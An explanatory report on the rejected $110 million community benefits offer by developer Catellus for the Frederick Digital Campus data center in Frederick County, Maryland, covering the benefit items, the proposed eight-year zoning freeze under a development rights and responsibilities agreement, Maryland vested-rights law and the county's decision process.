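# The $110 Million Community Benefits Offer for Maryland's Frederick Digital Campus

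## What was offered in Frederick County, and by whom?

The Frederick Digital Campus is a data center development on about 2,100 acres near Adamstown, in Frederick County, Maryland. On 1 September 2026, its master developer, Catellus, offered to pay for roughly $110 million in community benefits, including school renovations, a community center and farmland preservation. It also proposed to build less and use less drinking water on the site. In return, it wanted the county to leave the campus's zoning and development rules unchanged for eight years, with a possible extension of up to five more. County Executive Jessica Fitzwater rejected the offer on 14 September, and the package never took effect.

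Some of the coverage suggests that the agreement had already been settled. Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Announces $110 Million Community Benefit Agreement* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fitzwater had announced the "establishment" of an agreement. Conduit Street, the blog of the state's association of counties, went further with its headline, *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus*. Both followed the county's own wording. Frederick County's *Community Benefit Agreement Feedback* (2026), the web page where residents could comment until 10 September, begins by saying that Fitzwater "has announced an agreement" and only further down explains that the document was the developer's draft, which she had not accepted.

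National attention came late. Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package* appeared on 14 September, the day of the rejection, and relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site. The next morning, a local radio station's *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Fitzwater had turned the package down after hearing residents' concerns. On the day of the rejection, Fitzwater also moved the end of a pause on new data center applications from 31 December to 1 July 2027.

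### The site

Alcoa made aluminum on the land at its Eastalco smelter from 1969 until 2005 and closed the plant for good in 2010, according to the Frederick County Planning Commission's *Livable Frederick Master Plan Amendment & Associated Zoning Map Amendment* (2025). *Quantum Frederick, Frederick County, MD*, a profile by the environmental group Nature Forward, reports that cyanide and fluoride were found in the groundwater in 1983 and that five old waste disposal sites were found between 2003 and 2005. The land is therefore a brownfield, a former industrial site with known or possible contamination. It is not on the federal Superfund list of badly polluted places, but a legal covenant with the state restricts the part where the smelter stood.

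The Frederick Digital Campus property is called Eastalco, Quantum Maryland or Quantum Frederick in older documents. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Frederick Data Center Sampling/Reports* includes a short guide to these names for residents.

Catellus' *Hyperscale Data Center Campus* lists 2.4 gigawatts of power "under development" and 17.4 million square feet of data centers "entitled", meaning the developer has permission to build them. As of June 2026, no data center on the campus was operating yet, according to Nature Forward. The group also found that the campus's planned 2.4 gigawatts exceeds the combined average electricity demand of Montgomery and Prince George's counties, the two most populous in Maryland. Comparing a planned total with an average probably overstates the difference somewhat, but the order of magnitude is right. *How data centers came to dominate politics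 in Maryland's purplest county* (Willis, 2026) calls the campus Maryland's only large-scale data center development.

A data center is a building that houses computers and the equipment to power, cool and connect them. "Hyperscale" has no single definition, but in practice it means a facility big enough for the largest cloud and AI companies, which often take a whole building or several at once. Duane Morris' *Local Governments Push Back Against Data Center Development* reports that the rules in neighboring Montgomery County treat any facility, or group of facilities, with a demand of at least 25 megawatts as a large data center. One building now under construction on the Frederick site would draw nearly three times that threshold, and the whole campus would draw almost a hundred times the threshold.

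The site was chosen mostly because it is near Loudoun County, Virginia, across the Potomac River. Loudoun contains Ashburn, the world's busiest data center market, but northern Virginia has become crowded and short of grid capacity. Data center companies like to be close to one another because their machines constantly exchange data, and distance slows the exchange. The Frederick site is about 20 miles north of the Loudoun cluster, and the project includes a 40-mile fiber-optic link to it, called QLoop, which tunnels under the river. Data Center Frontier's *Circling Back* describes a design with 34 conduits, room for more than 235,000 strands of fiber, and a round-trip time for data of under a millisecond. With so little delay, a computer in Frederick would be as good as one in Loudoun for many purposes.

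The land was attractive too. In the Maryland Department of Commerce's *Maryland Commerce, Frederick County Announce Purchase of Former Alcoa Eastalco Site* (2021), the buyers emphasized its historically reliable power supply, presumably in part because the site had been an aluminum smelter, and smelting takes enormous amounts of electricity. They also cited its industrial zoning and closeness to Virginia. The state had just begun to exempt qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment for up to ten years. The site was also large, in an area that the county's 2019 master plan had described as the county's largest concentration of undeveloped land with industrial zoning.

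### The companies

Quantum Loophole, an Austin, Texas firm founded in 2019, began the project. It planned to prepare the land, power, water and fiber for a whole district of data centers, then sell plots to the companies that would put up the buildings. Its chief executive, Josh Snowhorn, called the firm "a wholesaler to the wholesalers". Most of the money came from outside the firm, which bought the site in 2021 in a joint venture with TPG Real Estate Partners, part of the asset manager TPG. CPE's *JV Buys $100M Site for Landmark Data Center* put the price at $100 million and the time to full build-out at about ten years.

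The buyer on paper was Quantum Maryland, LLC. It is also the county's counterparty in the draft agreement and a party in the court cases, though newspapers generally write "Catellus" instead.

The partnership went badly. The first company to sign up, Aligned Data Centers, pulled out after state regulators refused to exempt its 168 diesel backup generators from a long approval process. In April 2024 construction stopped when the state raised concerns that drilling for the fiber link had released clay into Frederick's water supply. On 1 August, in a friendly announcement, Quantum Loophole named a new lead developer, Catellus (2024), which had spent 40 years redeveloping old military bases, airports and industrial land. In September, TPG asked the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specializes in company disputes, to remove Quantum Loophole from the project altogether. DCD's *TPG seeks to remove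 Quantum Loophole from $5bn Maryland data center project* noted that TPG wanted to replace it with Catellus, its own affiliate.

According to Data Center Frontier, TPG accused Quantum Loophole of failing to apply for necessary permits, breaking infrastructure commitments in a letter of understanding with Frederick County, hiring contractors who trespassed on neighbors' land, and redesigning a drainage system to get around a state permit. TPG also complained that its partner would not share proper budgets. Quantum Loophole sued back for breach of contract and of fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in a partner's interest.

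The two sides settled without a court deciding who was right, and Quantum Loophole (2024) announced the terms on 23 December. TPG became manager of the project and Catellus its sole developer, Quantum Loophole gave up any active role, and both sides dropped their claims. It is unknown whether Quantum Loophole was paid to leave. Snowhorn declined to say when a reporter asked him, according to DCD's *Quantum Loophole no longer involved in Quantum Frederick project*.

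TPG owns Catellus, so the manager and the developer now belong to the same group. The company that made the county an offer in September 2026 was therefore not the one that had made the original promises about the site, although the investor behind it had been involved from the start.

Catellus prepares the campus, and other firms build the data centers. The largest builder so far is Rowan Digital Infrastructure, which the investment firm Quinbrook founded in 2020 and in which Blackstone bought a significant minority stake in April 2026. Rowan constructs buildings and leases them out, and it has three projects on the site, called Bauxite I, II and III. Amazon is the tenant at Bauxite II and described itself in a handout for residents as the building's future operator. Nature Forward also lists Amazon's cloud business at Bauxite I.

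Quinbrook's *Leading hyperscale data centre developer at the heart of the AI boom* describes the 231-megawatt Bauxite I as "fully delivered" in late 2025, but Nature Forward found that nothing on the campus was operating half a year later. Both can be true if "delivered" means that Rowan had handed over the finished buildings and the tenant still had to install its machines.

Aligned returned after Maryland passed a law in 2024 that freed backup generators from the approval process that had driven the company away. It broke ground on a 75-acre parcel in February 2025. In March 2026, Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Aligned Tops out New Maryland Data Center* that the frame of the second building, a 72-megawatt facility, was complete. Aligned plans four buildings with a total of 264 megawatts.

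Quinbrook expects Rowan's three projects to reach about 625 megawatts by 2027. Aligned's four buildings bring the total to just under 900 megawatts, a little more than a third of the 2.4 gigawatts that Catellus advertises. (Quinbrook also mentions a planned load of more than one gigawatt for the Bauxite campus, which would bring the share to about half.) On either figure, a large part of the campus was still only planned when Catellus made its offer, and that part depended much more on the county's rules in a few years' time.

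### Who decides in Frederick County

Three bodies have a say over those rules. The county executive runs the administration and negotiates for the county. The County Council makes the county's laws and has the final word on zoning. The Planning Commission reviews development plans and advises the Council on zoning changes. It also decides some matters itself. Catellus, for example, needed the Commission's approval for its proposal to move or shrink its planned buildings.

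The offer combined two kinds of contract. In a community benefits agreement, a developer promises local residents or government money, facilities or limits on its project. In a development rights and responsibilities agreement (DRRA), a Maryland contract, a developer takes on commitments and the local government freezes the rules for the developer's land for a set time. Catellus put its community benefits in a DRRA, so the county could get them only by agreeing to the freeze.

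Maryland has allowed DRRAs since 1995, and Frederick County's *Development Rights and Responsibilities Agreement* dates the county's own law to 2007. One such contract led to a lawsuit that began in the county's circuit court and reached the state's highest court, which ruled on it in *Lillian C. Blentlinger, LLC v. Cleanwater Linganore, Inc.* (Watts, 2017). But the county had never entered into a DRRA under its present charter, which provides for an elected executive, and officials were partly working out the procedure as they went. The law required the executive to negotiate "in open session". After consulting the county attorney's office, County Executive Fitzwater took this to mean that the county should publish the developer's first draft and ask for comments. As a result, she was celebrating an agreement that she had not yet decided whether to accept.

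Acceptance would have been only an early step. A developer first submits a petition, which the executive reviews and negotiates before deciding whether to take it forward. If she does, the draft goes to the Planning Commission, which must find it consistent with the comprehensive plan for where and how the county should grow. The Council then holds a public hearing and votes on a resolution to authorize the contract. The executive and the developer can sign only after that vote.

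Fitzwater could not have concluded the deal alone, but she had the power to end it herself. She faced no legal deadline and could have opened more rounds of public comment or asked Catellus for better terms. Instead, she rejected the deal four days after the comment period closed, before the draft had gone to the Planning Commission or the Council.

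## What would the $110 million have paid for, and how would the campus have changed?

If the deal had gone through, Catellus would have paid for seven things, most of them in or around Adamstown. Nearly two-thirds of the money would have gone to an elementary school and recreation. Catellus would also have built about a fifth less floor space than it was allowed, set aside 433 acres as a nature reserve, and eventually used much less drinking water.

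Frederick County published the list on its comment page. *Catellus Agreement Would Bring $110 Million in Community Benefits to Adamstown* (Key, 2026) reported the same amounts on the afternoon of the announcement.

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll Manor Elementary School | $30 million | Renovations |
| Community center and recreational space | $40 million | A new Adamstown park ($30 million) and youth recreation ($10 million), according to Gibson |
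| Workforce and technical education | $14.5 million | A training center, and career and technical education |
| Farmland preservation | $10.5 million | Protecting agricultural land from development |
| Berms, planting and trails | $10 million | Earth banks, landscaping and paths, mainly along the edge of the campus |
| Community solar | $5 million | Lower energy bills for Adamstown residents |
| Fire engine | $1 million | The Carroll Manor Volunteer Fire Company |
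| **Total** | **$111 million** | |

The items add up to $111 million, so the county apparently rounded down for its announcement. Conduit Street wrote "more than $110 million", which fits that total.

National coverage of the offer contained two mistakes, both in a Tom's Hardware article. The school money was for renovating an existing school, but the article said the deal included "new schools", and its headline mentioned a "$30 million elementary school". Catellus also planned a water reclamation system for the campus, which the article counted as part of the $110 million. That system isn't one of the seven items, and its cost would have been in addition to the $110 million.

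### The individual items

The county did not describe the renovation at Carroll Manor Elementary, give its full cost, or state how much the school system had already budgeted for it. That budget matters because the developer's $30 million would mostly have freed public money for other schools if the school system was going to renovate the building soon anyway. Otherwise, Carroll Manor would have gained a renovation it had no prospect of getting for years.

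Fitzwater formed the Frederick County Data Centers Workgroup in 2023 to advise on data centers, and its *Community Benefits Subcommittee Recommendations* called school construction and renovation projects "urgently required". The subcommittee wanted a personal property tax, which applies to business equipment such as servers, and saw it as a possible way to fund these projects. In its draft, Catellus promised to publicly support a state law that would let the county levy this tax on data centers. The promise has no dollar value in the package, but an annual tax could easily be worth more to the schools than a single payment.

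Recreation was the largest item, at $40 million. WCBM's *Frederick data center deal promises $110M. What does the developer get?* (2026), a summary of a Baltimore Sun article, calls the $30 million project Adamstown Regional Park. The community center on the county's list would presumably have been in this park, since the park and the youth recreation money together account for the whole $40 million. The county listed no money for the staff and maintenance that a park and a community center need every year.

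The workgroup's subcommittee used an earlier Maryland agreement as its model, between the casino company MGM Resorts and Prince George's County. Under that agreement, half of the jobs created would go to local workers. Frederick County's summary of the Catellus offer includes a training center but no such hiring quota. Training helps residents only if someone then hires them, and a data center employs few people for its size once construction ends.

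The $10.5 million for farmland in the Catellus offer followed from a county policy. In July 2025, Fitzwater proposed a map that would limit data centers to about 2,500 acres in and around the old smelter site. One principle behind the map, according to Frederick County's *Data Centers*, was to preserve five acres of farmland for every new acre of data center development. In a letter the county published, a resident objected that the county meant to do this through community benefits agreements and could not enforce it as a condition of rezoning. The proposed map covered roughly 400 acres more than the campus. If those are the "new" acres, the county would need to protect about 2,000 acres of farmland, which the $10.5 million would cover at $5,250 an acre. If the campus's 2,100 acres also counted, the money would fall far short.

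Community solar is a shared installation whose output lowers the bills of subscribing households. At roughly $2 per watt, $5 million would buy 2.5 megawatts. That could have helped a few hundred households with their bills, but it is only about a thousandth of the power planned for the campus.

### When Catellus would have paid

The value of the package also depended on when the money would be paid. At 5% interest, $111 million paid at the end of an eight-year contract is worth about $75 million on the day of signing.

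Frederick County's public summary included no payment dates and no event, such as the issue of a building permit or the opening of a data center, that would make a payment due. The county also did not explain whether Catellus would build the community center or only fund it, or who would own the finished building. Residents had ten days to check the draft contract for these terms and comment on them.

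The county was clearer about disputes, which either side could have taken to court or to arbitration, in which a neutral third party decides the case. If the county had broken the agreement, it might have had to return funds and pay penalties. This suggests that Catellus would have paid at least part of the money while the contract was still running. If a future council had broken the freeze on the campus's rules, the county could have had to repay $30 million that the school system had already spent on Carroll Manor.

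The county's summary does not cover what would have happened if Catellus had stopped building halfway, a realistic possibility since much of the campus was still only planned. If the payments had depended on construction, a fall in demand for data centers could have delayed much of the money or stopped it altogether. Fixed payment dates would have put that risk on Catellus instead.

The amounts could also have changed. The county told residents that it might revise the list of benefits in response to their comments.

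### A smaller campus with a nature reserve

Catellus offered to cut the planned data centers by about 3.3 million square feet, according to Conduit Street. The cut would have been 19% of the 17.4 million square feet Catellus had permission to build, and the county described it as "nearly 20 percent". About 14.1 million square feet would have remained, more than twice the floor area of the Pentagon.

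The cut applied to what Catellus was allowed to build, most of which did not exist yet. Fitzwater was accurate on this point when she said that the agreement "reduces the impact of already approved data center development". But a developer gives up less when it surrenders permission for buildings it might never have built. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the 17.4 million square feet Catellus expected to build.

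The cut in floor area would not necessarily have reduced the campus's electricity use. The county mentioned no limit on power, and Catellus could probably have fitted the full 2.4 gigawatts into the smaller campus, because newer AI hardware uses far more power per square foot than older servers did. At 2.4 gigawatts, shrinking the campus from 17.4 million to 14.1 million square feet would have raised the average from about 138 watts per square foot to about 170. Neighbors would have seen fewer or smaller buildings, but the power lines and backup generators might have stayed much the same.

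The nature reserve would have covered about a fifth of the site, less than the 600 acres that the previous developer, Quantum Loophole, had promised. Center Maryland's *Quantum Loophole breaks ground on 600-acre nature reserve in Frederick* (2024) relayed the company's announcement in April 2024. A month later, Cutlip's *University of Maryland, Including Two ENST Faculty and Students, to Help Reshape* (2024) described how university experts and students would design that reserve, which would be open to the public. The University of Maryland expected the mature forest to store nearly 2,800 tons of carbon a year, absorb rainwater and muffle noise from the data centers. The plan also included trails for residents.

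The 433 acres were 167 fewer than in that plan, a drop of more than a quarter. The project had also included open land from the start. Frederick County Planning Commission's *Quantum Frederick Preliminary Plan* (2021) already had seven open space parcels alongside 29 building lots. A developer can abandon a reserve it has announced unless a permit or contract requires it. The 2026 offer could have added certainty because Catellus would have accepted binding limits on which land it could develop.

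### Less drinking water

Catellus promised to use 80% less drinking water, but according to Conduit Street, the cut would take effect only once the campus's system for cooling with reclaimed water (treated wastewater) was complete. The county left this condition out of its list and gave no completion date for the system.

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and many data centers remove that heat by evaporating water. Warm water flows through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat into the air. The operator replaces what evaporates with water that does not need to be drinkable. Other data centers use a closed loop, in which the same water circulates through sealed pipes and gives off its heat without evaporating. They need very little water once the loop is full, though they tend to use more electricity.

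The difference matters to water utilities. Frederick County, Virginia, which is unrelated to the Maryland county, tells developers that its utility can easily serve cooling systems that use less than 35,000 gallons a day. It warns that evaporative systems use a lot of water and send back concentrated wastewater that may be difficult to treat.

The limit for the Maryland campus was about thirty times as high. Frederick County Division of Water and Sewer Utilities' *Presentation to Data Centers Workgroup* (2024) put it at 1.1 million gallons of potable cooling water on the day of highest use. The likely source of reclaimed water was the county's Ballenger-McKinney wastewater plant, which was discharging about 7.5 million gallons of treated water a day.

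The plant first treats the sewage as it does now. Further filters then remove fine particles, and disinfection kills the remaining germs. Pumps send the water to the campus to top up the cooling towers. It travels through pipes that are separate from the drinking water network, and usually purple so that nobody connects a tap to them by mistake. As water evaporates in the towers, the salts in the remainder become more concentrated, so operators regularly drain some of it to the sewer and replace it.

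A similar project is under way in Stafford County, Virginia. Jacobs' *Advancing a reclaimed water supply for data centers in Virginia*, written by the engineering firm that advises the county, describes advanced filtration, ultraviolet disinfection and about ten miles of purple pipe, with a peak capacity of 6 million gallons a day. Frederick would have needed much less. If the 80% cut is measured from the limit of 1.1 million gallons, reclaimed water would have replaced 880,000 gallons on the busiest day, or about 12% of the plant's discharge. (The county did not state what it measured the cut from, so this is only a guide to the scale.)

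The plan for reclaimed water was at least two and a half years old when Catellus made its offer. The county's water utility told the workgroup in January 2024 that the campus would have separate pipes for cooling water, so that it could switch to a non-potable supply later. GEI Consultants' *Environmental Management Plan* (2024) shows a 12-inch water line with a 16-inch line for "potable cooling water" beside it. The developer was already preparing for the switch, but the utility presented it as an option and set no deadline. A binding commitment to switch would have improved on that, though by less if it had no date.

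Neither the county nor Conduit Street said how much the system would cost. The county's rules require the developer to design, build and pay for it, though the county already owned some of the infrastructure. The companies on the campus would have recovered some of the cost over time through lower water bills, because the utility charges users of non-potable water 60% of its residential standing charge and 60% of a standard rate for the water itself.

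The Catellus offer would have reduced demand on the drinking water system, but it would not necessarily have left more water in the river. Water that evaporates from a cooling tower does not return to the river, whether it came from a drinking water plant or a wastewater plant. Maryland therefore applies its rules on water consumption in the Potomac basin to both sources. Anyone who consumes more than a million gallons a day must have a plan to stop, cut consumption below that level, or make up for it with stored water when the river is low.

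Some of the saving might have happened anyway. Aligned Data Centers' *Aligned Frederick Data Center FAQs* describes closed-loop cooling that gives off heat without using water. If most companies on the campus chose similar designs, they would use far less water than the limit allows, even without reclaimed water.

### The amendment behind the deal

The whole package depended on a second approval. Frederick County has an Adequate Public Facilities Ordinance (APFO), a law that ties new development to sufficient roads, water, sewers and schools. A developer estimates the demand its project will create and promises the necessary improvements in a "letter of understanding" with the county. For water and sewers, the county checks capacity when it reviews the site plan and again before it issues building permits.

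The campus has had such a letter since 2021. Catellus now wanted to amend it to move some of the development to other parts of the property, reduce the size of the data centers and cut potable water use. Frederick County said the amendment would "lock in" the smaller floor area, the lower water use and the land available for building. The $110 million offer was part of the DRRA, which could take effect only if the amendment passed.

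Since 2012, county law has allowed an APFO review to form part of a DRRA, but in this case the two ran separately. Frederick County Division of Planning and Permitting's *Development Rights and Responsibilities Agreement (DRRA)* (2026), the application form, states that the DRRA procedure does not replace a separate APFO review. The Planning Commission would therefore have had to approve the changes to the campus as well as review the DRRA. If it had rejected the changes, the school, the park and everything else on the list would have lost their funding.

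The amendment was also partly for Catellus's own benefit, because being able to move its buildings would let it adapt the site to what its customers want. The county said the amendment would "allow" Catellus to change its project. It is therefore hard to know how much of the smaller floor area was a concession and how much was a redesign Catellus would have wanted anyway.

### New benefits and existing duties

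How much of the package went beyond addressing the campus's own effects? Frederick County Council's *Development Rights and Responsibilities Agreements* revised the county's law on these contracts. One of its stated aims concerned "enhanced public benefits", a phrase that suggests more than a developer would owe anyway.

By that standard, the school, the recreation money and the training center qualify most clearly. They come to $84.5 million, about three-quarters of the total, and none of them repairs a particular harm from the data centers. The $10 million for berms, planting and trails is mostly mitigation, since earth banks and trees hide buildings and soften noise. The fire engine would serve the whole area, but the nearby fire company would also have a vast industrial site to protect. The money for farmland and solar power falls in between. It would compensate the county for lost open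 land and residents for high energy bills, but it wouldn't change anything on the campus itself.

The smaller floor area, the water savings and the reserve are all mitigation, because they would have reduced the project's burden without giving residents anything new. They may still have mattered more to people living beside the campus than some of the money did.

The developer also owed road improvements as a condition of being allowed to build, whether or not the county accepted the 2026 offer. In August 2024, the Frederick County Planning Commission (2024) considered an earlier amendment to the letter of understanding, which moved several of these improvements forward from later phases and sped up payments into escrow, an account that holds money until it is needed. The amendment did not change the maximum rush-hour traffic from the phase it covered or the expiry date of the APFO approval,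 15 December 2035.

The offer might have overlapped with earlier obligations only in trails. The 2024 amendment included extra funding for a path along New Design Road, and Catellus's offer also included trails. But the county described the $10 million as paying for "additional" landscaping, berms and trails, so it probably did not cover the New Design Road path.

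## What would the developer have received in return?

Catellus would mainly have received certainty about zoning. For eight years, and possibly thirteen, the county could not have changed the zoning rules to stop Catellus from finishing the campus, except to protect health, safety or welfare. The county would also have promised not to obstruct permits for the site and to defend them in court at its own expense. These promises were valuable because Maryland protects a developer's right to build only at a very late stage.

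### When a right to build becomes safe

A developer has "vested rights" once a change in the law can no longer take away its permission to build. In 1993, Maryland's highest court ruled in *Prince George's County v. Sunrise Development* that these rights vest only when construction begins on a structure that the public can see. Until then, a county can forbid a project even after issuing a building permit, normally the last approval. A developer's lawyer later told a Frederick County hearing that "zoning is up for grabs" until these rights vest.

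A large campus is especially exposed to this risk. Its developer pays for land, roads, pipes and power connections years before the last buildings go up. That spending does not protect a parcel that is still empty under the *Sunrise* rule.

Maryland's legislature responded in 1995 by authorizing DRRAs. Watts (2017), in *Lillian C. Blentlinger, LLC v. Cleanwater Linganore, Inc.*, found in the law's history that legislators had known of two remedies from other states. One set an earlier vesting date for every project, and the other let local governments and developers negotiate protection case by case. Because legislators chose negotiation, a Maryland county can ask for something in return.

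Counties also liked the idea, partly because of *Dolan v. Tigard* (1994), in which the US Supreme Court required a government's demands on a developer to be roughly proportional to the project's effects. Data centers add few pupils, so Frederick County would struggle to demand $30 million for an elementary school as a condition of a data center permit, but it can accept the same money in a voluntary contract. According to Watts, the state's association of counties supported the 1995 bill partly for this reason. State law does not let a county force a developer to sign, so the agreement must also offer something the developer wants.

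The state law freezes the local rules on a property's use, density and intensity as they stand on the day the contract is signed. Under one broad exception, the local government can still enforce a newer rule if it determines that the rule is essential to public health, safety or welfare.

### The Blentlinger case

Frederick County's present law on DRRAs grew out of a dispute over 279 acres of farmland belonging to the Blentlinger family. Developers worry about reversals like those on this land. The county marked it for housing in 2006, withdrew the designation in 2007 and restored it in 2012.

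In 2014, the family's companies applied to build 720 homes there. The Board of County Commissioners allowed 675 and agreed to a 25-year DRRA. The contract was filed in the land records on 24 November 2014, a week before an elected executive and council replaced the board.

The local group Cleanwater Linganore and several residents sued. They argued that the companies had promised almost nothing beyond what the law already required, so the county had received no consideration, the thing of value that each side must give to make a contract binding. The circuit court disagreed, but in February 2017 the state's intermediate appeals court sided with them and held that a DRRA was void without "enhanced public benefits" for the county.

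Maryland's highest court reversed that decision in November 2017. Watts, who wrote the opinion, found no mention of enhanced public benefits in the state law or its legislative history. The court held that ordinary consideration was enough and that the companies had provided ample consideration. They had accepted a limit of 675 homes on land where the zoning might have allowed as many as 1,674. They had also agreed to wait until 2020 for most building permits and offered 24.5 acres for a middle school if the school board wanted the site.

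The county defended the contract in the lower courts, then argued in the highest court that the contract was invalid. It apparently cited the 2014 election to explain the switch. Litigation over DRRAs in the area continued after the final ruling. In November 2025, an appeals court opinion by Kehoe (2025) addressed another challenge by Cleanwater Linganore, this time over a school construction fee for a project subject to a DRRA. The developer in that case is called New Market 279, so the land is probably the same.

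### What the county now requires

The Blentlinger ruling settled what state law required but left counties free to ask for more. County Executive Jan Gardner first tried to do so 18 days later. Frederick County Council's *Bill No. 17-18* (2017) would have made enhanced public benefits compulsory and limited each DRRA to five years, with one extension of up to five more. By February 2018 there was a new draft, *Bill No. 17-18* (2018), which would have abolished DRRAs in the county but left existing ones in force.

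The county kept DRRAs in the end, but with stricter rules. Frederick County Council's *Bill No. 19-05* (2019), in force since July 2019, requires a developer to provide benefits "above and beyond" what the law would otherwise require. The contract must describe these benefits, estimate their value and specify when the developer will provide them. Before the contract expires, the developer must transfer any promised land and provide a financial guarantee, such as a letter of credit, for any public facility it has promised to build or improve.

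The bill sets no minimum value for the benefits, so an offer of $1 million could meet the requirement as well as one of $110 million. A developer could also benefit from more than seven years of an eight-year freeze before giving the county any security for a promised building, unless the county negotiated an earlier date.

Bill 19-05 was stricter about the freeze itself, allowing a new DRRA to freeze only zoning rules. Other local laws apply to the property as they change, and the developer pays every fee at the rate in force when it is due. In 2016, an appeals court had allowed the Casey agreement, another Frederick County DRRA, to freeze a long list of local laws beyond zoning. The judges reasoned that a county could otherwise undermine a project by changing its rules on subdivisions or site plans.

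The bill also limits new contracts to eight years, with one extension of up to five. The original text proposed a five-year limit, which the Council raised before passing the bill. Eight years is still less than a third of the term in the Blentlinger contract.

Catellus could apply for a DRRA even though its data center campus would have no homes. The bill's introduction says that it limits DRRAs to "residential developments of 900 or more dwelling units", but the binding text applies this minimum only to projects "with a residential component", and lowers it to 600 homes in certain mixed-use districts. An opponent might still have used the introduction to challenge a signed agreement, though the binding text would probably have prevailed.

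### The terms of the draft

Catellus asked for the longest term the county allows. It would have had to request the extension at least 90 days before the contract expired, and the Council would have had to approve it after a public hearing.

During the term, the county could not have rezoned the campus, downzoned it (limited the owner to less building or less intensive uses), or otherwise reduced its eligibility for data centers. The one exception, according to Frederick County, was for "health, safety, or welfare reasons applied county-wide".

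That exception is narrower than the one in county law, which covers new zoning rules that protect residents of "all or part of" the county. Suppose a future council wanted larger setbacks between generators and homes in Adamstown. County law would let the council apply them to the campus if it found them essential to residents' health. Under the draft, Catellus could have objected that the rule was not county-wide. County law would probably have overridden the contract, since it specifies what a DRRA "may not prevent", but the county might have had to win that argument in court.

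WCBM reported that the county would also have agreed not to hinder applications or approvals for the property. If Fitzwater had signed the agreement and then extended the pause on data center applications, Catellus could have argued that the county was in breach, which could have made the pause difficult to apply to the campus.

Counties usually defend their own decisions, but the Blentlinger case suggests why a developer would want a written promise that the county will pay for the legal defense of approvals. In that case, the county stopped defending a contract it had signed and joined the side attacking it. Under the Catellus draft, a new administration that did the same when neighbors challenged a permit would have broken the agreement.

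Frederick County's summary gives no amounts for the refunds and penalties the county might have owed after a breach, but money might not have been the most important remedy. The Blentlinger contract let each side ask a judge to order the other to keep its promises, and an order to honor the old zoning could be worth more than a refund to a developer with half-finished plans.

Catellus gave up little by promising to support a county tax on data center equipment, since only the state legislature could pass the necessary law and most of the tax would fall on the companies that own the servers. But the promise might have removed an opponent from the legislative debate. The freeze covered only zoning, so it would not have shielded the campus from the tax.

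### Where the process stopped

Fitzwater's decision on the petition was the third of eight steps, so the draft never reached the Planning Commission or the Council. The county would have had to advertise the Council's hearing in a newspaper for two consecutive weeks, starting at least 14 days beforehand. Even a signed DRRA becomes void if nobody records it in the land records within 20 days, and anyone it harms has 30 days to appeal.

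County documents differ on when the negotiation should happen. Frederick County's explanation for residents puts it before the executive decides on the petition. The application form from the Frederick County Division of Planning and Permitting puts it after the decision, once the developer has paid a filing fee of $2,926 plus $25 an acre (about $55,000 for this campus). The form also mentions possible public work sessions with the executive or the Council. By the form's sequence, Fitzwater rejected an opening draft before formal negotiation had started, although the county and Catellus had been in talks earlier in the year. The county's law on DRRAs does not prevent Catellus from filing another petition.

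### How much of the campus was already protected?

The freeze was worth less if Catellus already had secure rights to build. Frederick County told residents that the company "already has these rights on part of the property" and that the agreement would extend them to the rest. The county did not say how large that part was.

Frederick County compared the rights in the draft to those that come with approval of a site plan, which shows the buildings on a lot. The available figures give only a rough idea of how much of the campus had that approval. In July 2025, the Frederick County Planning Commission reported that 1,311 acres, about 62% of the campus, had preliminary subdivision approval, which divides land into lots but does not authorize a particular building. The Commission had approved many site plans on the campus, but probably not for all 1,311 acres, so 62% is best treated as an upper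 limit.

Part of the subdivision approval was also due to expire. When the Planning Commission considered the first 1,054 acres in December 2021, its staff noted that approval would last until 15 December 2026. Unless the county had since extended it, that approval had three and a half months left when Catellus made its offer.

The *Sunrise* test would protect less than site plan approval does, because it requires visible construction. Even if all of Rowan and Aligned's buildings had risen above ground, Catellus would still have lacked vested rights for nearly two-thirds of the power it hoped to sell.

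A council can protect projects without a contract. Frederick County Council's Bill 25-05, *Siting Requirements to Apply to Critical Digital Infrastructure Facilities*, introduced new siting rules for data centers but exempted any project whose developer had already submitted a site plan. The first version would have exempted only projects with an approved plan, but an amendment widened the exemption. That was generous to developers, but a less friendly council could leave such an exemption out of its next bill.

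### Downzoning with and without the agreement

Suppose the county and Catellus had signed on 1 January 2027, and voters in 2030 elected an executive and a council opposed to further data centers. Catellus has put roads and water pipes on a 200-acre parcel but has no site plan for it. The new executive proposes a map that removes the parcel from the overlay zone, the only area where the county allows data centers. The Planning Commission reviews the map, and the Council adopts it in 2031.

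Without the DRRA, Catellus can no longer build data centers on the parcel. It has no vested rights because it has no visible structure there, regardless of how much it has spent on pipes. It might still use the land for other industry, presumably at a much lower profit. If it had an approved site plan but had not started building, its position would be less clear. The county treats such approval as protection, but approval alone is not enough under the *Sunrise* test, so Catellus might need an exemption like the one in Bill 25-05.

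Under the DRRA, the Council could adopt the same map, but the 2027 zoning would still apply to the parcel until 1 January 2035. To stop construction sooner, the county would have to show that the change was essential for health, safety or welfare, persuade Catellus to end the contract, or break it and accept the consequences. Any building on which construction had visibly begun before 2035 would gain vested rights in the normal way and could stay after the contract ended. Empty lots would lose their protection on 1 January 2035 unless the Council then in office granted an extension.

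Eight years would probably have been enough to start most of the campus. About 1,500 megawatts remained beyond Rowan and Aligned's projects, and starting all of it in eight years would have taken roughly 190 megawatts a year, a little less than one building the size of Bauxite I.

That protection would have cost Catellus about $74,000 for each of those 1,500 megawatts. Data centers commonly cost around $10 million a megawatt to build, so the package would have added less than 1% to the construction cost. If a downzoning would cost Catellus $500 million in lost profit, the $111 million package would pay for itself once the chance of a downzoning exceeded about 22%. If Catellus made all the payments at the end of the eight years, the threshold would fall to about 15% at 5% interest. Both probabilities seem plausible in a county that had just paused new data center applications. The $500 million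 is only an illustration, and the calculation ignores any value the changes to the site had for Catellus.

### Binding future leaders

Some residents and elected officials objected that the deal would take decisions away from future county leaders, according to WCBM. Fitzwater was running for reelection in November 2026. County officials serve four-year terms, so an eight-year contract signed around then would have lasted about two terms, and with the extension it would have run into a fourth.

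Frederick County replied that the agreement covered only the campus, and that a future council could still shrink the overlay zone elsewhere. This was correct but did not answer much of the objection. The campus made up about five-sixths of the zone on Fitzwater's 2025 map, and presumably worried most people who wanted fewer data centers. A council also cannot redraw the map unless the executive proposes the change.

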